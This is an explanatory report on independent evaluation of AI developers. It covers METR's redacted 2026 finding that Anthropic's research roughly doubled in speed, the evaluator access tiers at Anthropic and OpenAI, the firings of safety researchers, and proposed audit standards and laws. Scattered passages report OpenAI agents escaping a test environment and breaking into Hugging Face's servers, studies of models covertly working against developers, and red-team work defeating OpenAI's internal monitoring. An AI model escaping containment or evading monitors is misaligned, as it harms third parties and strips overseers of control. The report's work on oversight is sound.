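If some evidence must stay secret, the developer should disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. Ideally, those reviewers could also run their own tests and inspect logs. The team wanted developers to answer challenges over several rounds. It also wanted the company rather than named employees to sign the case, because criticism is easier to give and to take when it is not aimed at individuals.

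One round of review took four person-months. The reviewers admitted that developers under commercial pressure would want something faster, but they did not know how much faster a good review could be.

Businesses that buy AI models also need this information. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues imagined a robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for its products. They started from DeepMind's case because it was available. A real company would want a similar document for the model it was buying, but they found that developers do not currently supply one.

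## METR's 2026 assessment of research speed at Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks studying confidential data at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's own AI development. On 5 November 2026, it reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic had removed from the report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case, by contrast, could quote everything they had read because all of it was public.

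### Why the speed of research matters

AI developers use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyze the results. If a better model speeds up this work, the next model arrives sooner and may speed it up further. In the extreme case, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs its successor without human help. Even without this, faster progress leaves a developer less time to check a new model before it helps build the next one. METR worried that extreme and risky abilities could appear suddenly, according to the German text of its report republished in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

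Anthropic's own rules also set a threshold for research speed. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, that the threshold is the point where AI fits two years of research progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

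In May, METR had objected that Anthropic's February risk report ignored the possibility of a large speed-up before AI could fully replace researchers. In the new assessment, METR looked for such a speed-up itself.

### What METR saw, and on what terms

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's summary of the data it received. The data included test scores for unreleased models, measures of computing power used in training, the company's spending on AI agents, staff surveys, and records of how much progress Anthropic credited to particular employees. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which covered a wide range of topics set in advance but not the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to supply relevant information.

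Two Anthropic researchers met METR often, collected data for it, ran analyses and commented on its work. METR believed the two knew as much as anyone at the company about measuring how AI speeds up research. An outsider would have struggled without their help, but relying on it meant that employees of the company under review did some of the analysis.

METR took no payment. It is funded by donations, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press (AP) story, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But AI companies give it free access to their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for testing.

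Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information from the report. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, and could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the findings depended on the removed material. These terms were better than the veto Anthropic had held in March because the company could no longer suppress an unwelcome conclusion, though it could still remove nonpublic information that supported one.

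### Measuring progress with an index

METR needed one scale for models released years apart. No single test will do, because early models score near zero on a hard test and later models all score near 100% on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index, devised by the research group Epoch AI, gets around this by combining many tests. It estimates a difficulty for each test and an ability for each model, so that a model's expected score depends on the gap between the two:

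expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s* × (ability − difficulty)))

Here *s* is how steeply scores on that test rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Tests that are hard enough for new models and easy enough for older ones link the generations. Anthropic's own version, the AECI, also uses the company's internal tests.

METR compared how fast Anthropic's models gained points on the AECI before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the later rate, a year brings as much progress as about 23 months did at the earlier rate, with an interval of 18 to 34 months.

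METR's overall judgment was slightly different in that it thought Anthropic was "likely" improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but only on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. That wider range allows for doubts about whether the index measures the right thing, which a confidence interval does not account for. METR attached no probability to the range, although thezvi calls it a confidence interval.

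Most of the METR staff who worked on the project accepted the estimate of around two, but the team still had considerable disagreements. METR had thought a marked speed-up would be surprising, because each gain in AI tends to be harder than the last and depends on more computing power. A finding is somewhat more believable when it goes against what the researchers expected.

### Choices that move the estimate

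The estimate of 1.9 depends on which models METR included, where it put the break in the trend and what it compared the recent rate with.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, possibly 1.3 or 3 |
| Philosopher Toby Ord, allowing for one unusually large training run | 1.4 |

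METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's because METR included data from models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, code-named Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July and the last in September or October. They are the latest points on a short trend line, so they strongly affect its slope. Outsiders cannot test these models to check their scores.

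The placement of the break can matter even more. In the spring, Anthropic estimated the trend up to Claude Mythos Preview, the model it announced in April. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of more than four. Only two months separated Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so the larger figure mostly measured one big jump.

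Ord's objection concerns the same jump. He argues that Mythos came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and that such runs usually bring a one-off gain. If the old rate was 15.5 points a year, progress 1.9 times as fast would be about 29.5 points a year, and progress 1.4 times as fast would be about 21.7. The dispute is over whether Anthropic can expect to gain the extra eight or so points again next year.

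METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) had not caused the speed-up. This does not completely answer Ord, because compute can grow at its usual average rate but arrive in large steps, and a year with a large step will look fast. His figure also falls within the range that METR would not have found surprising, though just outside its confidence interval.

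METR warned that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025, the baseline for the comparison, may have been unusually slow. If it was 20% below normal, for example, the speed-up over the normal rate would be about 1.5 rather than 1.9.

According to Rodriguez, Anthropic's gain also looks smaller when METR compares the company's models with other developers'. METR's two explanations are that Anthropic may simply have been catching up, which a company can do quickly without help from AI, and that its models may have been less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' were.

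Finally, the index covers tasks whose answers a computer or a language model can grade. Research also involves vaguer work, such as deciding which problem is worth a month of effort, and METR did not know whether models were improving as quickly at that. Chan and Huamani discussed this caveat at length in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, another version of the AP story.

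The index can also understate progress. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August risk report put Model 2 only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI. But Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. The second test is arguably more relevant to a study of whether AI speeds up research.

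Rodriguez reports that METR tried other statistical methods, used other sets of tests and left out certain models, and that nearly every version gave a figure of about two. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, expected to cast doubt on the result but was convinced after checking what he could with public data. Rerunning the numbers guards well against a fluke in the method, but it cannot show whether 2023 to 2025 was a fair comparison or whether gradable tasks fairly represent the work.

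### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the current speed-up, and its best guess, with a lot of uncertainty, was about 80%. If the whole speed-up is a doubling and other factors account for 20% of the increase, Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI would be multiplying that by about 1.67.

The evidence for the 80% is harder to judge than the evidence for the doubling. Rodriguez reports that the speed-up seems to have started in October 2025, about when Claude could first write code on its own for hours at a time. But METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, which weakens the timing as evidence that AI was the cause. A stronger argument is that the speed-up lasted. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR did not think these could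 explain why it continued for a year.

Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers.

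Even if an answer of 12 were accurate, the company's research might be only about twice as fast. In a hypothetical example, a research step takes one day of staff work and one day of waiting for an experiment to run. If AI speeds up the staff work by a factor of 12, the step takes about 1.08 days, so research goes 1.85 times as fast. Unless Anthropic gets more computers or runs fewer experiments, further gains in staff productivity would hardly help.

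Counts of computer code have a similar weakness. Anthropic reported in June, in *When AI builds itself*, that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, but it warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated from the eightfold increase that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and his figure is for one researcher's output, not the pace of the whole company.

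Interviewees told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and made few contributions entirely on its own. One described promising ideas that came up because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Anthropic's own measurements for August fit this account. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company judged Claude able to complete most of a task from a brief instruction, under human oversight, in 26% of its AI research work, up from below 1% in February. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area that Anthropic measured. Because the ratings come from Anthropic, they support METR's interviews but are not independent of them.

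### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. The methods section of the public version has a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR wrote that this table, or explanations elsewhere in the text, covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. But it admitted that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had told it to remove.

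METR's published text and the commentaries on it give a rough idea of the division:

| Subject | What METR could publish | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | AECI scores and the estimate of 1.9 | Other evidence that influenced METR's judgment |
| Role of AI | Some interview material and staff polls | Most of the reasoning behind the 80% |
| Possible bottlenecks | METR saw none likely to stop progress within 12 months | The analysis of each bottleneck |
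| METR's access | A summary of the kinds of data | The detailed description |

METR had not seen evidence of a serious bottleneck, meaning a shortage of something like computing power or data that would slow research down. It was not confident in this finding, and its view had changed several times as it got more information. Without the analysis, a reader cannot tell whether METR closely examined each possible shortage and ruled it out or whether Anthropic had too little data for anyone to say, and the two cases call for very different levels of concern.

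The redactions in the Opus 4.6 report made little difference to METR's conclusions, but this time the missing material was central. Rodriguez reports that, according to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, and that the removed evidence made METR take the doubling more seriously. If so, the public case is weaker than the one METR saw, and critics of the benchmark scores are addressing only the part that Anthropic left unredacted.

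METR acknowledged that the report failed to make the evidence transparent, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgment far more than was ideal, given how much was at stake. It added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together.

The redactions are more harmful because experts disagree about what the hidden evidence means. Readers have to trust METR's interpretation, and a second group of experts might have reached a different one. If the evidence were a single clear measurement, such as the temperature of a reactor, readers would only need to trust METR to copy it down correctly. METR reported its internal disagreements, but nobody outside can judge which side was right.

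Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions on the day of publication in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that Anthropic had removed a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

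The argument about rivals is convincing for research methods. If Anthropic has found a way to double the pace of research with AI, publishing it could speed up everyone else. The argument is less convincing for summary figures, such as the speed-up in each area of research, although even those might help a rival decide where to look. But the argument also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and the company alone decided how far to apply it.

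It is unclear which conclusion Anthropic would have preferred. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, and investors may like hearing that its products are improving twice as fast. But the same finding suggests greater risk and brings Anthropic closer to obligations under its own policy. McCandlish wrote that METR had "complete independence" in forming its conclusions and that many of them matched his own.

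### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic had published its own view in its risk report of 14 August, two days after METR started work. The report ran to 186 pages and covered events up to 15 July. It also disclosed Model 2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). According to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but was less confident than before because its best tests of the relevant skills had saturated. A test is saturated when models score so well on it that it can no longer be used to distinguish between them.

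According to Rodriguez, the public risk report put the speed-up at "less than a factor of 2", but METR got 1.97 when it used Anthropic's private numbers. If her figure is right, the public statement was true but misleading, because a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3, with years to go before the company reached its threshold of 2. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends well to either side of 2, so an estimate of 1.97 with similar uncertainty would be about as consistent with having crossed the threshold as with being just short of it.

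There may be a more innocent explanation. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes Anthropic's August claim as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI, while METR's 1.9 compares Anthropic's progress with its own past. The two can differ because some of the speed-up since 2025 has causes other than AI. On METR's best guesses, a total speed-up of two means that AI multiplies the pace by about 1.67. If Anthropic's threshold of two refers to the contribution of AI alone, the company may not have reached it. If it refers to the total speed-up, 1.97 was almost there.

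Whichever version it had in mind, Anthropic could have published the estimate, its range and the comparison it used. Rivals would have learned almost nothing from these about how to speed up their research.

Anthropic later changed its position. According to Rodriguez, it stated in a filing for its share sale that it had crossed the line, based on the current pace and what it expected from its next models. It said it was evaluating the implications. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already written that the company seemed to have crossed the line, based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy. McCandlish had promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed, its position under the policy and new steps on safety and security.

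Anthropic chose to invite METR. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, may ask for an outside review of a risk report, but thezvi notes that the Trust had not asked for one of this report when it came out. METR still reviewed two of the report's sections separately, publishing its review of the section on misaligned models on 20 October and its review of the section on automated research on 5 November, the same day as its assessment of research speed.

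### How the doubling was reported

Most of the press coverage was more accurate than its headlines. AP and Infobae both reported that METR was unsure of the figure and that Anthropic had redacted the report. AP opened by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", which is close to METR's finding, but mentioned the restriction to well-specified tasks only further down.

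METR's estimate of 1.9 cannot show whether Anthropic slowed down after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September for developers to slow the improvement of their models. METR measured a trend over a year, and Amodei made his appeal in the last two months of that period. Infobae nevertheless ran a headline saying that Anthropic "has not put the brakes on" AI.

Other writers treated the number as more exact than it was. Patrick Wood, who introduced METR's text on uncutnews.ch, cited its argument and its 153 uses of the word "acceleration" when he shortened the doubling time in his personal forecast of AI capabilities from 3.1 months to 3.0. METR's estimate was not precise enough to justify such a small adjustment.

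Researchers who already worried about AI changed their forecasts more. Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, said he had been seriously wrong and moved his forecast toward superintelligence within one or two years. Shlegeris put the chance that AI companies would build it within a year at about one in three. These researchers are informed, but their new forecasts are not further evidence for the doubling because they were reacting to the same report. Tadepalli's check is stronger evidence because he chose his own data.

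The obvious next step for governments would be to read the full report. thezvi supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thought legislators should see the 100 pages and whatever else the company knew. A confidential reading would largely answer McCandlish's objection, because legislators do not train AI models and would not need to publish the details. It would also let people outside METR and Anthropic, perhaps with their own technical advisers, judge whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusion.

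## Who chooses, pays and restricts outside reviewers of AI companies

Outside reviewers see an AI company's confidential material under a contract, and the company chooses whom to invite, how much to show them and what they may publish. For example, Anthropic decides who can read METR's full report, unless Congress subpoenas it. The team that became METR tested GPT-4 and an early Claude model under nondisclosure agreements, and had no right to tell anyone outside the two companies what it found. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, nobody should call that work an audit. As recently as June 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

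That July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the companies promised outside reviewers better terms. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them "employee-like access". Since then, contracts have given some reviewers far better terms than others.

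### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Their access was roughly what the company's own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic was also developing three tiers for outside evaluators, which Reuters described:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
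| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

The step from the first tier to the second matters most to the public, because an evaluator in the first tier publishes only what Anthropic accepts, however much it has seen. Without that restriction, even an evaluator with limited access can tell readers what it did not see.

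SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio's published rules give developers no authority to remove unfavorable findings, but the first tier requires Anthropic's approval. These terms are compatible only if Anthropic uses its approval solely to protect confidential details. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

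METR is the only reviewer in the third tier so far. Anthropic gave up the veto it had held over METR's review in March, and can now require only narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question these as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed its own conditions for developers: private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic seems to have met much of this, and it has encouraged employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on AI alignment (whether models do what their developers intend).

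Press reports disagree about Anthropic's restrictions on customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access*, an early version of a Reuters story, lists these as grounds for redaction, as does UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch article. A later version of the Reuters story, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, says they are off limits to METR. The difference matters because only a reviewer who has seen a redacted fact can tell readers whether it affects the conclusions.

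METR's heavily redacted study of research speed came out three weeks later, but it is probably not a fair test of the October terms, because METR had started it in August and Anthropic had a broader right to redact it. The first report under the October terms will show what "narrowly defined" means in practice.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that large banks get whole teams of rotating examiners, whereas six people reading a developer's internal documents would spend most of their time keeping up. A bigger difference is that bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot choose or remove them.

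In September, before it announced METR, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Faculty had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to get businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Accenture therefore has a stake in the reputation of the product its evaluators are testing, though the evaluators may well do honest work. The companies' press releases did not address this potential conflict of interest.

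### The talks over publication

Amodei's promise of no editorial control proved hard to turn into contracts. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators.

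Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it would redact confidential information but did not want approval over the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

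These replies leave the companies a lot of control. Reuters saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Almost everything a reviewer learns inside an AI company is confidential in some sense, so a company with the right to remove confidential information can remove most of the evidence for a finding. Someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that reviewers sometimes need information the company regards as crucial intellectual property in order to judge the risk.

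The negotiators discussed two other safeguards against leaks. One was to have company employees observe the embedded evaluators at work, which would probably make it harder to get frank answers from staff. The other was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That is reasonable for an individual who has seen a company's training methods, but applying it to whole organizations would reduce the supply of reviewers in a field with only a few dozen organizations worldwide.

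### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation is a useful example because the reviewers disclosed so much about OpenAI's terms. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also gave access to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI. METR's *Featured Research* lists the investigation among the risk assessments for which METR accepts no compensation.

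Three researchers, two of them from METR, did the work. OpenAI planned for two days on site, but the researchers found gaps in the data, and the investigation grew to six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. Between them, they had at most 18 working days on site. There was so much material that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They warned that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

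OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They stood by the findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that harsh treatment might deter developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this risk had influenced their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

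Few reviewers admit this, and the admission is the best evidence that control over access can affect what a reviewer writes. The METR and Redwood researchers may have been right to worry, because the public would have learned less overall if a blunter report had ended such investigations. But readers cannot know what the blunter report would have said.

### Three dismissals

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired him and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The three published their accounts on 8 October.

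Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking, which he denied. Wang wrote that OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She wrote that she had once needed the inbox for her job and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

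OpenAI denied punishing anyone for speaking out. In a statement to NPR, included in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said that all three fired employees had broken its policies more than once and that their mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader also strongly agreed with the recommendations in a letter from the three, which included keeping outside evaluators. METR declined to comment.

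Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's account or the researchers' is right, because OpenAI has not published details of what the researchers did, and the researchers have an obvious interest in their own version. The effect on future reviews may be much the same either way. The most important error METR found at Anthropic emerged when it asked staff for details, and employees will volunteer less if they don't know what separates helping a reviewer from leaking. A written rule on what staff may tell reviewers would help whichever account is right.

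### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI named four organizations for the first phase of its embedded assessments. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
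| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, though METR sets its own priorities within it |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

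Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. It will write two reports, including a list of questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Its rules on interviews are tighter. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. Otherwise, OpenAI would have to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain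 how it limited the conclusions, but it could not repeat the claim.

There is a good reason for such a rule. Employees can be mistaken, and a reviewer should not publish office gossip. But the rule gives OpenAI the most control over problems that left no written record, which a reviewer is also least likely to find without an employee's help.

The assessors do not have the access an employee would ordinarily have. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Korbak called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to "quietly walk back". Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright,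 objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. It replied to critics that no standards exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

A narrow review can still find problems. According to METR's *Updates*, one employee each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found new vulnerabilities. Apollo will have much more time. If its six people work full time, they will spend 24 person-months at OpenAI, six times as much as the outside review of DeepMind's safety case took.

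More seriously, thezvi pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Goodfire also differs from the other three in that its main readers are OpenAI's staff, and thezvi thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

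### Donors, free access and friends

METR can afford to refuse the companies' money. Its listed donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and the AI Security Institute. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and the free computing power it gets when it uses AI products give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It works out of Constellation, a research center that also hosts some AI company staff. Some people who worked directly on one of its evaluations had "close personal relationships" with company employees. METR says it recently adopted a conflict of interest policy that weighs the skills it needs against potential bias.

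Robin Bloomfield, who helped review DeepMind's safety case, told NPR that ties like these are hard to avoid. He said that anyone with the right expertise has probably encountered the people they are assessing. His own career has included nuclear safety and government work on AI evaluations. METR's published reviews list serious objections to Anthropic's arguments, which is some evidence against the suspicion that METR is lenient with its friends.

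Reviewers' dependence on companies for access is a harder problem. "The companies can almost dictate terms," said Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that their privileged access comes at a cost. Replacing METR with a group that had no friends at Anthropic would not solve this, because the new group would also need Anthropic's permission. More donations would not solve it either, because they pay for staff but do not secure access to unreleased models. A reviewer has real independence from a company only if someone else guarantees its access or if losing that company's cooperation would matter little to it.

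### Standards that evaluators have set themselves

Evaluators have tried to improve their position by agreeing on minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Several evaluation organizations have also adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard associated with the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Evaluators that follow it answer questions about test conditions and their own conflicts of interest.

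Under the AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. According to SecureBio's disclosure on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, OpenAI agreed to five before the public release, so SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, and it then got only four. The standard didn't lengthen the test, but readers of the disclosure know that SecureBio had a fifth of the recommended time. Without the standard, they might have seen only that an independent group had tested the model. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said that short deadlines are common and that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

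In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed something closer to a financial audit. Auditors would use confidential information to check a developer's claims and assess its practices against outside standards. They would cover the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions, because a model can do harm without being released to the public.

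The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly speak only about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the organization. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
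- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them in any way that mattered.

METR's October access at Anthropic probably meets some of the requirements for AAL-2. OpenAI's four assignments look closer to AAL-1, because each covers a limited subject. Even a very good review today therefore relies a fair amount on the company's honesty, as METR's first review of Anthropic did.

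Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between jobs in the industry and jobs in auditing. Standard contracts would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A nonprofit with government-approved standards would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the auditors of listed American companies. Companies could still publish redacted reports, but their boards, and in some cases regulators, would get the full text. Brundage and colleagues also want new ways to pay auditors, because an auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to please it.

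Three of the authors worked at METR, two at Apollo and one at Transluce, all of which could gain work or influence if audits became routine. The paper notes that most authors contributed to particular sections and do not necessarily endorse all of it.

### The federal peer review bulletin

American government agencies have had firmer rules for their own science since December 2004. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the White House, issued a bulletin that month requiring peer review of influential scientific information before an agency releases it. The strictest rules are for major assessments, such as those that could have an impact of more than $500 million in a year. An agency generally cannot use its own employees to review these assessments, and it must publish the reviewers' names, their report and its own written response.

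Under the bulletin, the agency still chooses the reviewers or hires someone to choose them, so it does not solve every problem of independence. But the bulletin sets rules in advance for several things that AI evaluators have to negotiate in each contract. A reader of a major federal assessment can see what the reviewers objected to and how the agency answered. The two versions of METR's Opus 4.6 review gave readers something similar, but only because METR and Anthropic allowed it.

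The bulletin was still in force in 2025. It has never covered private companies, so a developer can publish a risk report without following any of these steps. If a federal agency based a major assessment on that report, only the agency's assessment would need peer review.

### What the law requires

NPR reported after the White House meeting of late September 2026 that no law required outside evaluations of AI models, but Illinois's SB 315, signed in July, requires some developers to undergo outside audits. California's SB 53 requires large developers only to disclose how they use outside assessors.

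California legislators proposed two further measures in 2025. Under SB 813, as introduced, the state would have licensed private organizations to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits. AB 1405 provided for a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report misconduct by them. A register would help because anyone can call themselves an AI auditor, a problem the contracts above do not address.

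U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI systems before their release. Developers would have no say in who reviews their systems, and the government would need to hire people with skills that AI companies pay very well for.

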